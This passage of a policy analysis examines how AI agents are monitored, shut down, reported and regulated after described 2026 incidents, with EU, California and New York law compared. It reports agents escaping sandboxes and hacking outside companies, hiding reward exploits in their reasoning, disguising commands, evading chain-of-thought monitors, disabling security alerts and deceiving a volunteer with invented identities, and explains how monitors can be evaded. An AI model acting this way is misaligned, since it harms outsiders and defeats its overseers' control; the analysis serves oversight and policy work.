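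The closest figure to a published detection rate is Anthropic's figure of about 83% for the automated reviewer of its coding agent. That figure covers overeager actions in everyday coding, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's alert times for escapes from a sandbox. A rule could at least make such figures comparable by requiring each developer to report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together, with the number and origin of the test cases, and to measure both rates again for every new model.

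A model or a malicious user could exploit precise knowledge of what the monitors cover, which is a reason not to publish every detail. Developers could instead give those details to a regulator or an outside evaluator and publish only the overall results.

### Protecting the monitor

A monitor is software, and an agent that can break into other companies' systems may be able to interfere with it. The agencies tell operators to prevent agents from accessing or altering the monitors and their logs. They also recommend that people and AI systems attack the monitors to find weaknesses, just as they would the sandbox. According to The Vanguard USA, operators should have a policy for shutting agents down if a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Without such a policy, an agent could keep running unobserved after its monitor crashed.

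A language model used as a monitor has to read text written by the agent it is checking, and that text could contain a prompt injection aimed at the monitor. The agencies therefore advise operators to treat everything a monitored model writes as a possible attack. They also suggest using models from outside the suspect model's family to cross-check the key facts in an investigation, because a monitor built from the same model might share its blind spots.

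One way to protect logs is write-once storage, which accepts new records but doesn't let anyone change old ones. OpenAI recommended it on 29 September in a set of proposed training practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Write-once storage preserves logs even if an agent later takes over the machine that produced them, but it can't correct a record that was false from the start.

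An agent can disable monitoring without hostile intent. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and turned off security alerts. An instruction to leave the monitors alone might have prevented this, but denying the agent permission to change them would have been safer. Such a permission is also fairly easy for a regulator to check, and much easier than a detection rate.

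### Reliance on the chain of thought

Much of this monitoring depends on the model's chain of thought. Tool calls record what an agent did, while its reasoning may also explain why and reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

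Training can destroy this advantage. If a model gets a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to conceal the misconduct instead of stopping it. OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit flaws in their scoring while hiding this in their reasoning, according to NDTV Profit. When a monitor flags an attempt during training, the company therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in the training data. It also proposes using automated graders that can't see the chain of thought.

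The drawback is that an agent that cheats successfully may keep its high grade, so training may strengthen the cheating. To address this, OpenAI proposes cleaning up the training tasks and adjusting the graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. The graders can't see the agent's reasoning, so they have to judge by its actions. These changes should reduce the cheating that graders can recognise, but any cheating they miss will still be rewarded.

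This limits what a regulator can sensibly demand. An order to train a model until its monitors stopped raising alarms might produce a model that hides its misconduct better. Similarly, in the October guidance, the agencies want a procedure for recovering from incidents during training that doesn't make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

A newer model can also be harder to monitor than its predecessor. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in its November safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi concludes that chain-of-thought monitoring has little value where it matters most, or soon will, though he accepts that monitors can still catch particular escape attempts when they have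 access to both the model's reasoning and its actions.

His conclusion goes further than the evidence he quotes, which covers only some tests and doesn't show how large the decline was. OpenAI also found that the new model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But the reported decline does make the company's July replay a weaker guide to future models, because the replay used behaviour recorded from older models and can't show how well the same monitors would work on GPT-6.2 Astra.

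A developer that relies on the chain of thought should therefore measure monitorability before each release and decide in advance what to do if it falls. It could restrict the model's access, or rely more on records that don't depend on the model's honesty, such as network logs and canaries. OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. A rule could also bar models below a minimum level of monitorability from working with sensitive systems, but there is no agreed scale yet for setting that level.

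### Monitoring agents in use

Companies that use agents have fewer means of monitoring them than the developers who train them. Participants in NIST's May workshop on AI incidents reported that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. One of their technical priorities was to record activity in the system's reasoning as well, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

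The records are often split between companies. When an agent runs on its vendor's servers, the vendor holds the trajectory, while the customer holds the logs of its own accounts, cloud services and code repositories. The co-founder in TechRadar advises customers to use those logs to learn how each agent normally behaves and to set alerts for any unusual behavior. The agent doesn't write these logs, so they are independent evidence of what it did. But the customer can't tell from an unusual login what the agent was trying to do, and may need the vendor's help to find out.

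In a separate report on the barriers to monitoring deployed systems, NIST recorded repeated calls for guidance. According to MeriTalk, NIST now plans to study how logging should change for AI incidents and may update SP 800-92, its guide to managing computer logs, to cover AI systems. Until it does, each company has to decide what to record.

### The conflict with customer privacy

A developer that keeps more records of how its models are used also learns more about its customers. A hospital or law firm may refuse to use a model if the developer's staff can read its conversations. Many businesses that use OpenAI's programming interface have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or responses after processing a request. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it may keep for review and reporting.

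Zero retention makes some misuse very hard to detect. OpenAI's existing safeguards for customers with zero retention judge each request separately, but a user can spread a harmful project over several conversations or accounts so that no single request looks alarming. This approach can also miss an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop, which Mynavi News' *OpenAI、ゼロデータ保持を維持する新安全技術 30日保持のAnthropicと異なるアプローチ* (2026) lists among the problems OpenAI wants to detect.

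Anthropic responded by keeping data for 30 days when customers use its most capable models. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Palantir's chief executive Alex Karp and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, expressed concern about this policy.

OpenAI chose another method, Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in a version still in development at the time, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI a limited signal that identifies the type of activity but doesn't include the text. Customers can investigate an alert in their own records and choose whether to share details in an appeal, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting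 AI misuse* (2026).

This protects customers well against curious or careless staff at OpenAI, but it removes the human investigator who would normally separate real alarms from false ones. With the invented rates above, OpenAI would receive about 1,009 signals, of which nine would be real, and its staff couldn't read the content to tell which. The automated stages would have to do nearly all the sorting, or the company would risk cutting off innocent customers. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that the company had explained little about how it would handle false positives. Appeals help innocent customers but give guilty ones no reason to share the evidence.

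If records are kept for 30 days, people have only that long to investigate with them. Anthropic found the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 about seven months later, and took 72 days to discover the false tip to the police. Under a 30-day limit, the records of both incidents would have been deleted by then. Keeping records longer would help such investigations but would increase the damage from a leak.

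The October guidance sharpens the conflict because the agencies want operators to keep time-stamped logs that let investigators reconstruct an agent's reasoning and tool calls. National Law Review advises that, before an incident occurs, companies reconcile this logging with their privacy duties, including the duty to collect no more personal data than necessary. Customer privacy is no reason to delete records early from a test environment that contains no customer data. A rule could therefore require long retention and full human access for training and test records, and set separate limits for customers' conversations.

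## Shutdown, incident reports and restart

A monitor's alarm prevents harm only if the operator acts on it. The operator has to stop the agent, find out what it did, tell the people it affected and decide when to restart it. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers all these steps, but it is voluntary. Laws in Europe, California and New York require developers to report some incidents to the authorities. The two state laws mostly cover incidents that kill or injure someone, and none of the summer's break-ins is known to have injured anyone.

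### What counts as a control incident

According to National Law Review, the agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. These limits can be explicit or implicit, so an agent can breach one that nobody wrote down. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one".

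A control incident is one caused by an AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident is an attack on a computer system. An agent that breaks into another company's servers causes both, but a control incident doesn't have to involve hacking. The agencies' examples include agents that move machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation.

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The agencies therefore exclude actions that result from prompt injection or from a backdoor that someone has built into the model to make it misbehave on a secret signal. But if an agent deletes a database because that seemed the quickest way to finish its task, the deletion is uninstructed.

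This distinction is hard to apply during an incident. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. The article points out that responders usually don't know an agent's intention at the time. They have an account name, a set of permissions and a log of actions. The point is sound, although BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in drawing attention to accounts. Responders should stop the agent first and classify the incident after they have read the trajectory and checked it for injected instructions.

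Japan's AI incident response framework judges an AI system by its observability and controllability. In engineering, observability generally means how well people can tell from the outside what a system is doing, and controllability how well they can steer or stop it. A company can assess both before anything goes wrong, whereas the US definition applies only to an event. The two properties also distinguish failures that the US definition groups together. Anthropic could have stopped its January test at any time, but didn't notice the break-in for seven months. OpenAI received an alarm on 19 July but took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs.

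### Stopping the agents and keeping the evidence

The agencies want operators to decide in advance what will trigger a shutdown. According to The Vanguard USA, the triggers should include unintended activity, failed controls and problems with the monitor itself. The affected run should then shut down automatically, and similar agents should pause. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, MeriTalk reported, which is a reason to automate the response.

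The operator has to decide which agents are similar. They might run the same model, work on the same task or use the same service. In July the important link was the shared package server, and pausing only the agents on a single task would have left most of the group running. The agencies also advise operators to investigate similar agents afterwards, in case they took part or the same control failed for them.

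When a run triggers an alarm, the agencies recommend preserving the model's weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the environment, and the sandbox and network logs, as far as the investigation requires. Checkpoints matter because training keeps changing the model. If an agent misbehaves on Monday and training continues until Friday, investigators can't rerun Monday's model to find out why it misbehaved unless someone saved a copy.

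Operators should also keep records of the actions and tool calls that the harness rejected, because these can show what the agent was trying to do and how often it tried. If a log contains only successful commands, a persistent attempt to escape might look like a single lucky guess.

This advice conflicts with the agencies' preference for single-use machines, because destroying a machine also destroys the evidence on it. An operator who follows both has to copy the machine's disk and logs to storage the agents can't reach, and delay automatic deletion while an alarm is open.

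The operator then revokes any credentials the agent accessed, rebuilds the compromised environments, and removes backdoors in code and hidden communication channels. Revoking credentials can be difficult because only the company that issued a key can cancel it, and the account holder who must request this may not know that the key has leaked. The BeyondTrust article describes an incident at OpenCode, a coding service, that exposed some users' keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night.

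### What to verify before a restart

Under the guidance, agents should not resume work until the operator has verified and strengthened containment. The operator should first rebuild from verified copies of the model weights, harness code, container images and tool settings. An operator can check a copy by comparing its cryptographic fingerprint with one recorded before the incident, since changing even one character changes the fingerprint. A match shows that the agent hasn't altered the copy, but the copy will still have any flaws that were in the original. The agencies therefore also want operators to patch the flaws the agent exploited, or report them to whoever can.

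Before the restart, operators should check that the monitors, logs, allowlists, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

There are two ways to test the new controls against the incident. The simpler is to feed them the recorded commands and see whether the filter blocks the commands or the monitor raises an alarm. The commands are the same each time, so a fault in the controls is easy to reproduce. The other is to restore the model to a point shortly before the incident and let it continue in the new environment. This also tests whether the model finds another way out, but it may act differently on each attempt. ExecutiveGov reported from the NIST workshop that such variation makes incidents difficult to reproduce.

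One clean rerun therefore proves little. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, its newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs. If a model has that rate and each run is independent, a single rerun will be clean 70% of the time, five reruns will all be clean about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and ten will all be clean about 3% of the time.

Even a perfect replay of an attack tests only the known route. A replay of the 5 July break-in would probably have failed against OpenAI's rebuilt package server, which the agents then escaped through a different flaw. Replay helps confirm a repair, but the operator also needs new attacks by people or AI systems that aren't limited to the old method.

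Restoring the sandbox after an incident during training doesn't remove what the model learned. The agencies call for recovery that doesn't reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident, which might mean discarding the affected runs or returning to a checkpoint from before them.

Finally, the operator documents its decision to restart and the remaining risk it has accepted, and prepares an incident report. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, argues that a clean restart isn't evidence that the operator has solved the problem, and that the operator should have to show that the revised controls survived a comparable challenge. The agencies recommend something similar, but their guidance is voluntary, so the operator decides whether its own evidence is good enough.

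### Telling the people affected

The agencies want operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if those systems were not the final target. In July, this would have included the two companies whose customers' accounts and software OpenAI's agents used as staging posts. Operators should also share timelines and transcripts with the affected organisations' responders, and pass on lessons to model developers, evaluation firms and infrastructure providers.

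After making any reports the law requires, they should voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should describe the unsanctioned actions and explain them, because a list of compromised machines doesn't show what the agent was trying to do. The agencies also recommend telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

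National Law Review's account of these practices includes no specific deadline for notifying victims. A deadline could make a large difference. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, according to the security vendor's co-founder in TechRadar. TechRadar's list of victims includes the country's Medicare portal. Until that notice, the people responsible for the portal may have had no reason to look for leaked data or replace credentials.

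Legal advice may also slow disclosure. National Law Review suggests having a lawyer direct investigations, where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege, which can keep a company's internal findings out of court. A company that follows this advice may be reluctant to share its findings with a victim who could sue it. It could instead give victims the times, addresses and commands they need to secure their systems, and keep its lawyers' view of who is liable confidential.

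### What the law requires developers to report

The table compares the main legal duties. In the EU entry, the deadlines come from the safety chapter of the Code of Practice and the fines come from the AI Act. California's reporting rules come from the text reproduced by CounselStack, a legal research site, and the state's definition of a critical safety incident comes from a bill analysis by Assembly staff. The New York rules come from a close restatement of the RAISE Act by IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher.

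| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving the model | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
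| California SB 53 | Access to or theft of weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; or certain deception of the developer by the model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
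| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A "critical safety incident", the term California also uses | 72 hours from determining that one occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so; 24 hours for the same imminent risks as in California | The state's new AI office | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large developers |

New York's AI office will sit within the Department of Financial Services, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The EU deadlines apply to the first report. The Code also calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

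ETO's copy of the California statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only reporting trigger that doesn't require actual harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it is exempt.

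A California incident report needs only the date, why the event qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The statute doesn't require the developer to send transcripts or explain what must change before a restart. The state exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised, combined information each year, starting in 2027. This protects trade secrets and details that attackers could use, but other developers may learn little from the published information.

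Safety staff protected by California's whistleblower law could report some incidents that their employer has no duty to report. The law's definition for whistleblowers, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, also covers theft of model weights that damages property without injuring anyone.

Federal guidance could eventually replace the state procedures. Each state's office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can satisfy the state's reporting rule by choosing to follow the designated document, but once it makes that choice, it breaks state law if it doesn't comply. Voluntary guidance could therefore become binding. The October practices are a poor candidate for designation as they stand, because they make reporting to CAISSI optional.

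Two bills in Congress, neither of which is law, would extend incident reporting. The Vanguard USA describes a Senate bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. According to the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the FRONTIER Act has four reporting triggers, three of which require no harm: unauthorised access to model weights, deception of the developer, and loss of control of a model.

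### Three cases from 2026

OpenAI's July case clearly meets the US definition of a control incident. Nobody directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they broke through a network control meant to contain them. The break-in at the package server on 5 July would also qualify, although it had not yet harmed an outsider. If OpenAI had reported it to CAISSI that day, the government would have known six days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

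The misconfigured test was probably a control incident. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target in Claude's instructions. The exercise implicitly limited Claude to attacking the practice systems, but it looked elsewhere when it couldn't reach its assigned target. Anthropic's mistake doesn't exclude the case, because the agencies list exploiting a weakness introduced by human error as an example of a control incident. The case is less clear than OpenAI's because one could argue that Claude followed its instructions and had the wrong address.

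UK AISI allowed internet access in its test, so Mythos 5 had no network barrier to break. The institute also hadn't told it to leave outsiders alone. But inventing identities to pressure a volunteer falls outside any reasonable reading of an exercise on a practice network, and unauthorised contact with outsiders is another of the agencies' examples. Eurasia Review calls this a near miss because the maintainer rejected the code and no known harm followed. Under the US definition it is a full control incident, because the agent had already gone outside its task. The agencies define a near miss as an event in which the agent almost crossed a limit, whatever the damage.

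The laws give different answers.

| Case | US guidance (voluntary) | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier defeated: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Control incident | Arguable, as deception of the developer | Probably reportable, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Misconfigured test: Claude Opus 4.7 | Probably a control incident | Probably not reportable | Depends on whether the breach was "serious" |
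| Internet access allowed: Mythos 5 at UK AISI | Control incident | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable, because the attack failed |

None of the cases meets California's first three triggers, since there were no known deaths or injuries and no damage approaching $1 billion. OpenAI's case might still meet the deception trigger, because the agents tried to avoid the scorer's notice and METR found that some of them had disguised their commands. The exemption for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply, since ExploitGym measured hacking skill. OpenAI could answer that the agents didn't tamper with its monitoring logs, or that their conduct didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident meets a trigger, and outsiders can't use a public records request to find out whether it filed a report.

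Claude Opus 4.7 attacked an outside company but is not known to have deceived Anthropic to get around its controls. Mythos 5 deceived the project's maintainers in UK AISI's test, but the reporting trigger covers only deception of the developer. UK AISI isn't a frontier developer, so it has no duty of its own to report. The maintainers could use California's reporting channel for members of the public, but the state doesn't have to review those reports.

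New York's act would give the same answers as California's if the state's office interprets "critical safety incident" in the same way. The act was not in force during the summer, and its shorter deadline would not make an incident reportable if it does not meet the definition. If all three rules had applied to OpenAI's case, and the company had learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, it would have had until 23 July to report in New York, 25 July in Europe and 4 August in California. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, so none of these deadlines would have forced earlier disclosure.

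The EU Code covers more because a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if no one is injured. It is somewhat unclear how the Code would apply, because the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never for sale, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was. The Commission also could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August, after the July break-ins. The Code could still miss a case like UK AISI's, in which nothing serious happened because a volunteer was cautious.

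### Reporting near-misses

The introduction to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that reporting lets the government monitor effectively in case advanced capabilities emerge that threaten the public. A rule that usually requires a report only after someone is injured is poorly suited to that purpose, because the authorities learn of the dangerous capability too late to prevent the injury. OpenAI's agents had found the message board and a way onto the internet by late May. A report then could have prompted other developers to check their own package servers.

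Broader reporting could produce more reports than anyone can read. The BeyondTrust article cites company research in which coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands over four weeks. If a harness blocked one command in 1,000 and each block counted as a near-miss, these agents alone would generate about 1,280 reports. Most would probably concern harmless mistakes, such as an agent trying to open a file it didn't have permission to read. The agencies' phrase "reasonably foreseeable" does little to help an operator decide which reports to send.

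A related objection is that small research teams may lack the expertise for protected logs, independent evaluations and careful reports. Eurasia Review concedes this and proposes common templates and shared facilities. Its suggested record would include the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond them, the evidence, how the incident was detected and contained, the effects on outsiders, and the conditions for resuming. This record is more useful than California's short statement and manageable for one serious event, but it would be excessive for every blocked command.

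These objections favour different rules for different events. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates formal reports to a designated authority from the ongoing sharing of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. A law could require a formal report within 72 hours whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to an outsider's system or defeats a barrier, even if nobody is injured. Developers could report less serious near-misses in batches, grouped by the control that failed. These rules would cover the July break-in at OpenAI's package server without requiring a separate report for every permission error.

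The hardest problem with these reporting deadlines is that they all depend on what the developer knows. New York's wording prevents a company from postponing its conclusion once it has the facts, but a company that never reads its transcripts may never have them. Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to search its records, and it then received bad publicity. If a wider law punished developers for every incident they found, searching less would be the safest legal choice.

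Penalties should therefore apply to late or concealed reports, and a prompt report of a near-miss should not itself lead to a fine. Developers must also be required to search for incidents. For example, a rule could give them 30 days to review the records of each cybersecurity test, with the reporting period starting no later than the thirtieth day, even if nobody had reviewed the records. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to report its January break-in by early March, about five months before the company discovered it.

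## What binding law requires in Europe and the US states

Incident-reporting laws apply only after something has gone wrong. To prevent failures, a law can instead require developers to isolate and monitor their models, make them publish how they do it, or let officials inspect the controls. EU law does some of all three. California and New York mainly require publication, Illinois will add audits, and the UK has no statute on frontier models.

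| Jurisdiction | Duty to isolate or monitor | Duty to publish | Power to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Indirect, through duties to reduce risk and secure the model | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |
| California: SB 53 | The developer must keep to its own published framework | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | None in the statute; a state office receives reports |
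| New York: RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | A new state office receives reports |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Similar approach to California's | Similar approach to California's | Annual audits from 2028 |
| UK | None | None | None |

### Article 55 of the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act contains its main safety duties for frontier developers, which apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, can spread widely, and significantly affects the EU market, for instance by harming public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that frontier models exceed.

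Developers of these models must evaluate each model, including by attacking it themselves, and assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from its development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents and "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*.

None of these duties mentions sandboxes or specifically requires developers to monitor what an agent does. The duty to reduce systemic risk is a better basis for requiring isolation than the cybersecurity duty, which only protects the model from attackers. An agent that attacks companies on its own could pose a systemic risk, and isolation is an obvious way to reduce it. The Commission would still have to show that the risk was systemic and the isolation inadequate.

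Recital 114, in the Act's introductory text, supports a broad reading. It says that developers should assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously, so a single check before release isn't enough. Recitals help courts interpret the Act but don't create duties of their own.

### What the Code says about sandboxes

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains in much more detail how a developer can meet these duties. It sets out ten commitments on safety and security, with an annex of specific security measures.

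The annex covers sandboxes under insider threats. In security work, an insider is usually an employee or contractor who misuses access, but the Code's definition also includes AI models. One of the annex's objectives is to reduce the risk of "self-exfiltration", in which a model accesses or transfers its own weights from secure storage. The measure it lists for this is "sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines and code execution isolation".

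This is the closest EU rules come to requiring a technical sandbox, but its purpose is to stop model weights from getting out. A sandbox could meet the Code's objective without preventing what happened in July, when OpenAI's agents took Hugging Face's code and passwords rather than model weights.

The distinction matters because a model's weights often sit on one group of servers while the commands it issues run on another. A developer could guard the first group well and leave the second connected to the internet. Anthropic's misconfigured test machines may well have been in this position. A lawyer could argue that the Code requires isolation of code execution wherever it happens, but the stated objective would still be to protect the weights.

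The annex also gives little detail on how a sandbox should work. It doesn't mention an allowlist, a limit on outgoing traffic or a check of the settings before a run. Its measures on network access are meant to keep unauthorised people out. Developers may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if they justify this to the AI Office. They may also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable.

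The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption shows that the drafters were thinking largely of theft, since a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. It makes less sense for an agent that might attack outsiders, because the agent could still do harm even though a more capable model is publicly available.

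The Code's detection requirements are firmer. Developers must install tools that detect intrusions or suspicious activity on all their networks and devices, and a security team must respond to alerts "in a timely and effective manner". In June OpenAI's staff let a run continue after such a tool had raised an alert. If a similar case came before the Commission, this measure would probably be more useful than the one on sandboxes, because it covers the response as well as the alert. But it belongs to a set of measures meant to protect the model.

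### Loss of control and the duty to stop

The Code's safety commitments go beyond its security annex by requiring developers to always assess four named risks, including loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If a developer finds this risk unacceptable, it must take measures to reduce the risk before continuing to develop, release or use the model.

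In principle, this could require a developer to stop training an agent it can't contain. But the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must define measurable risk levels, justify them and include a safety margin, and the AI Office can question the result. To act against a weak barrier, an official would have to show that the developer's overall judgement was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that a required filter was missing.

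The Code also leaves developers some choice in how they monitor models. It lists "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs" as one example of a safety measure. A separate commitment requires monitoring after release and suggests methods such as user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, privacy-preserving logs and checks of hidden chains of thought. Developers must take this list into account but don't have to use every method. The commitment applies only once the model is on the market, so it would not have required anyone to read the transcripts of an agent in training.

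The Code may increase the need for isolation. It tells developers to test models with tools like those they will have in real use, and to give evaluators access, where appropriate, to versions with the fewest safeguards. These conditions are good for finding out what a model can do, but they are close to those in which the summer's tests went wrong. Samwald and colleagues recognise that wider access creates risks and call for "appropriate security measures for the evaluations", but they describe these as risks to the model's security and set no matching rule to protect outsiders from the model under test.

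### What the developer has to disclose

Most disclosure under the Code goes to the regulator. A developer gives the AI Office its full safety framework and, by the time it releases a model, a report on that model. The report explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, describes the safeguards and their limits, and includes at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The developer may redact only what national security laws require.

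The developer must also update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or near miss. So if an agent escapes, the developer can't leave its old risk assessment in place, even if nobody was hurt. The developer must also tell the AI Office about changes that affect its safeguards, such as the model's chain of thought becoming harder for people to read.

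The public gets much less. Developers publish summaries of the framework and the reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken their security. An outside researcher might learn that a company uses sandboxes but not whether the sandboxes' networks are open.

### The legal weight of signing

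Signing the Code is voluntary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. *Article 55* requires a company that neither signs the Code nor follows a recognised European standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

Signing the Code makes compliance with the Act easier to demonstrate. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so it carries less legal force than a recognised European standard.

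The Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, not for breaking the Code itself. But a broken commitment would be evidence that the company had failed to reduce a risk or secure a model as the Act requires. Under the Act, the Commission must also take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The sandbox measure is therefore more than a suggestion for a signatory, although the company can still argue that a different safeguard served the same purpose.

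### The Commission's powers since August

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now require documents under Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information needed and a deadline, and must warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92.

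Article 92 lets officials evaluate how a model behaves, but this is not an inspection of the sandbox that contains it. If they test the model through another connection, they may not encounter a misconfigured filter at the developer's data centre. They could demand network diagrams and test logs under Article 91, but neither article expressly provides for inspectors to visit the developer's premises.

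The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. It can also fine the developer.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" and keep its formal powers in reserve. Two days before those powers took effect, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them privately before making the summer's incidents public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

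The first binding requests followed in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Most of them had to answer questions about copyright and training data. Developers of the most advanced models received separate requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

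That question is broader than the purpose of the Code's sandbox measure, since a model can break out of its environment without taking its weights. The Commission can still ask it because Article 91 covers any information needed to show compliance with Article 55. But asking it doesn't mean Article 55 requires an escape-proof environment, which OpenAI's later tests suggest would be very hard to build.

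In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as targets of an investigation. Both had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. By late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

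The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies by the end of the year or in January 2027. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing the replies. As of early December, it had fined neither company.

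Its capacity to check those replies is limited. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety before the powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, along with several researchers and members of the European Parliament, argued that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and the use of computing power.

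### Does the Act apply to a test?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious legal defence in Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption covers the summer's tests.

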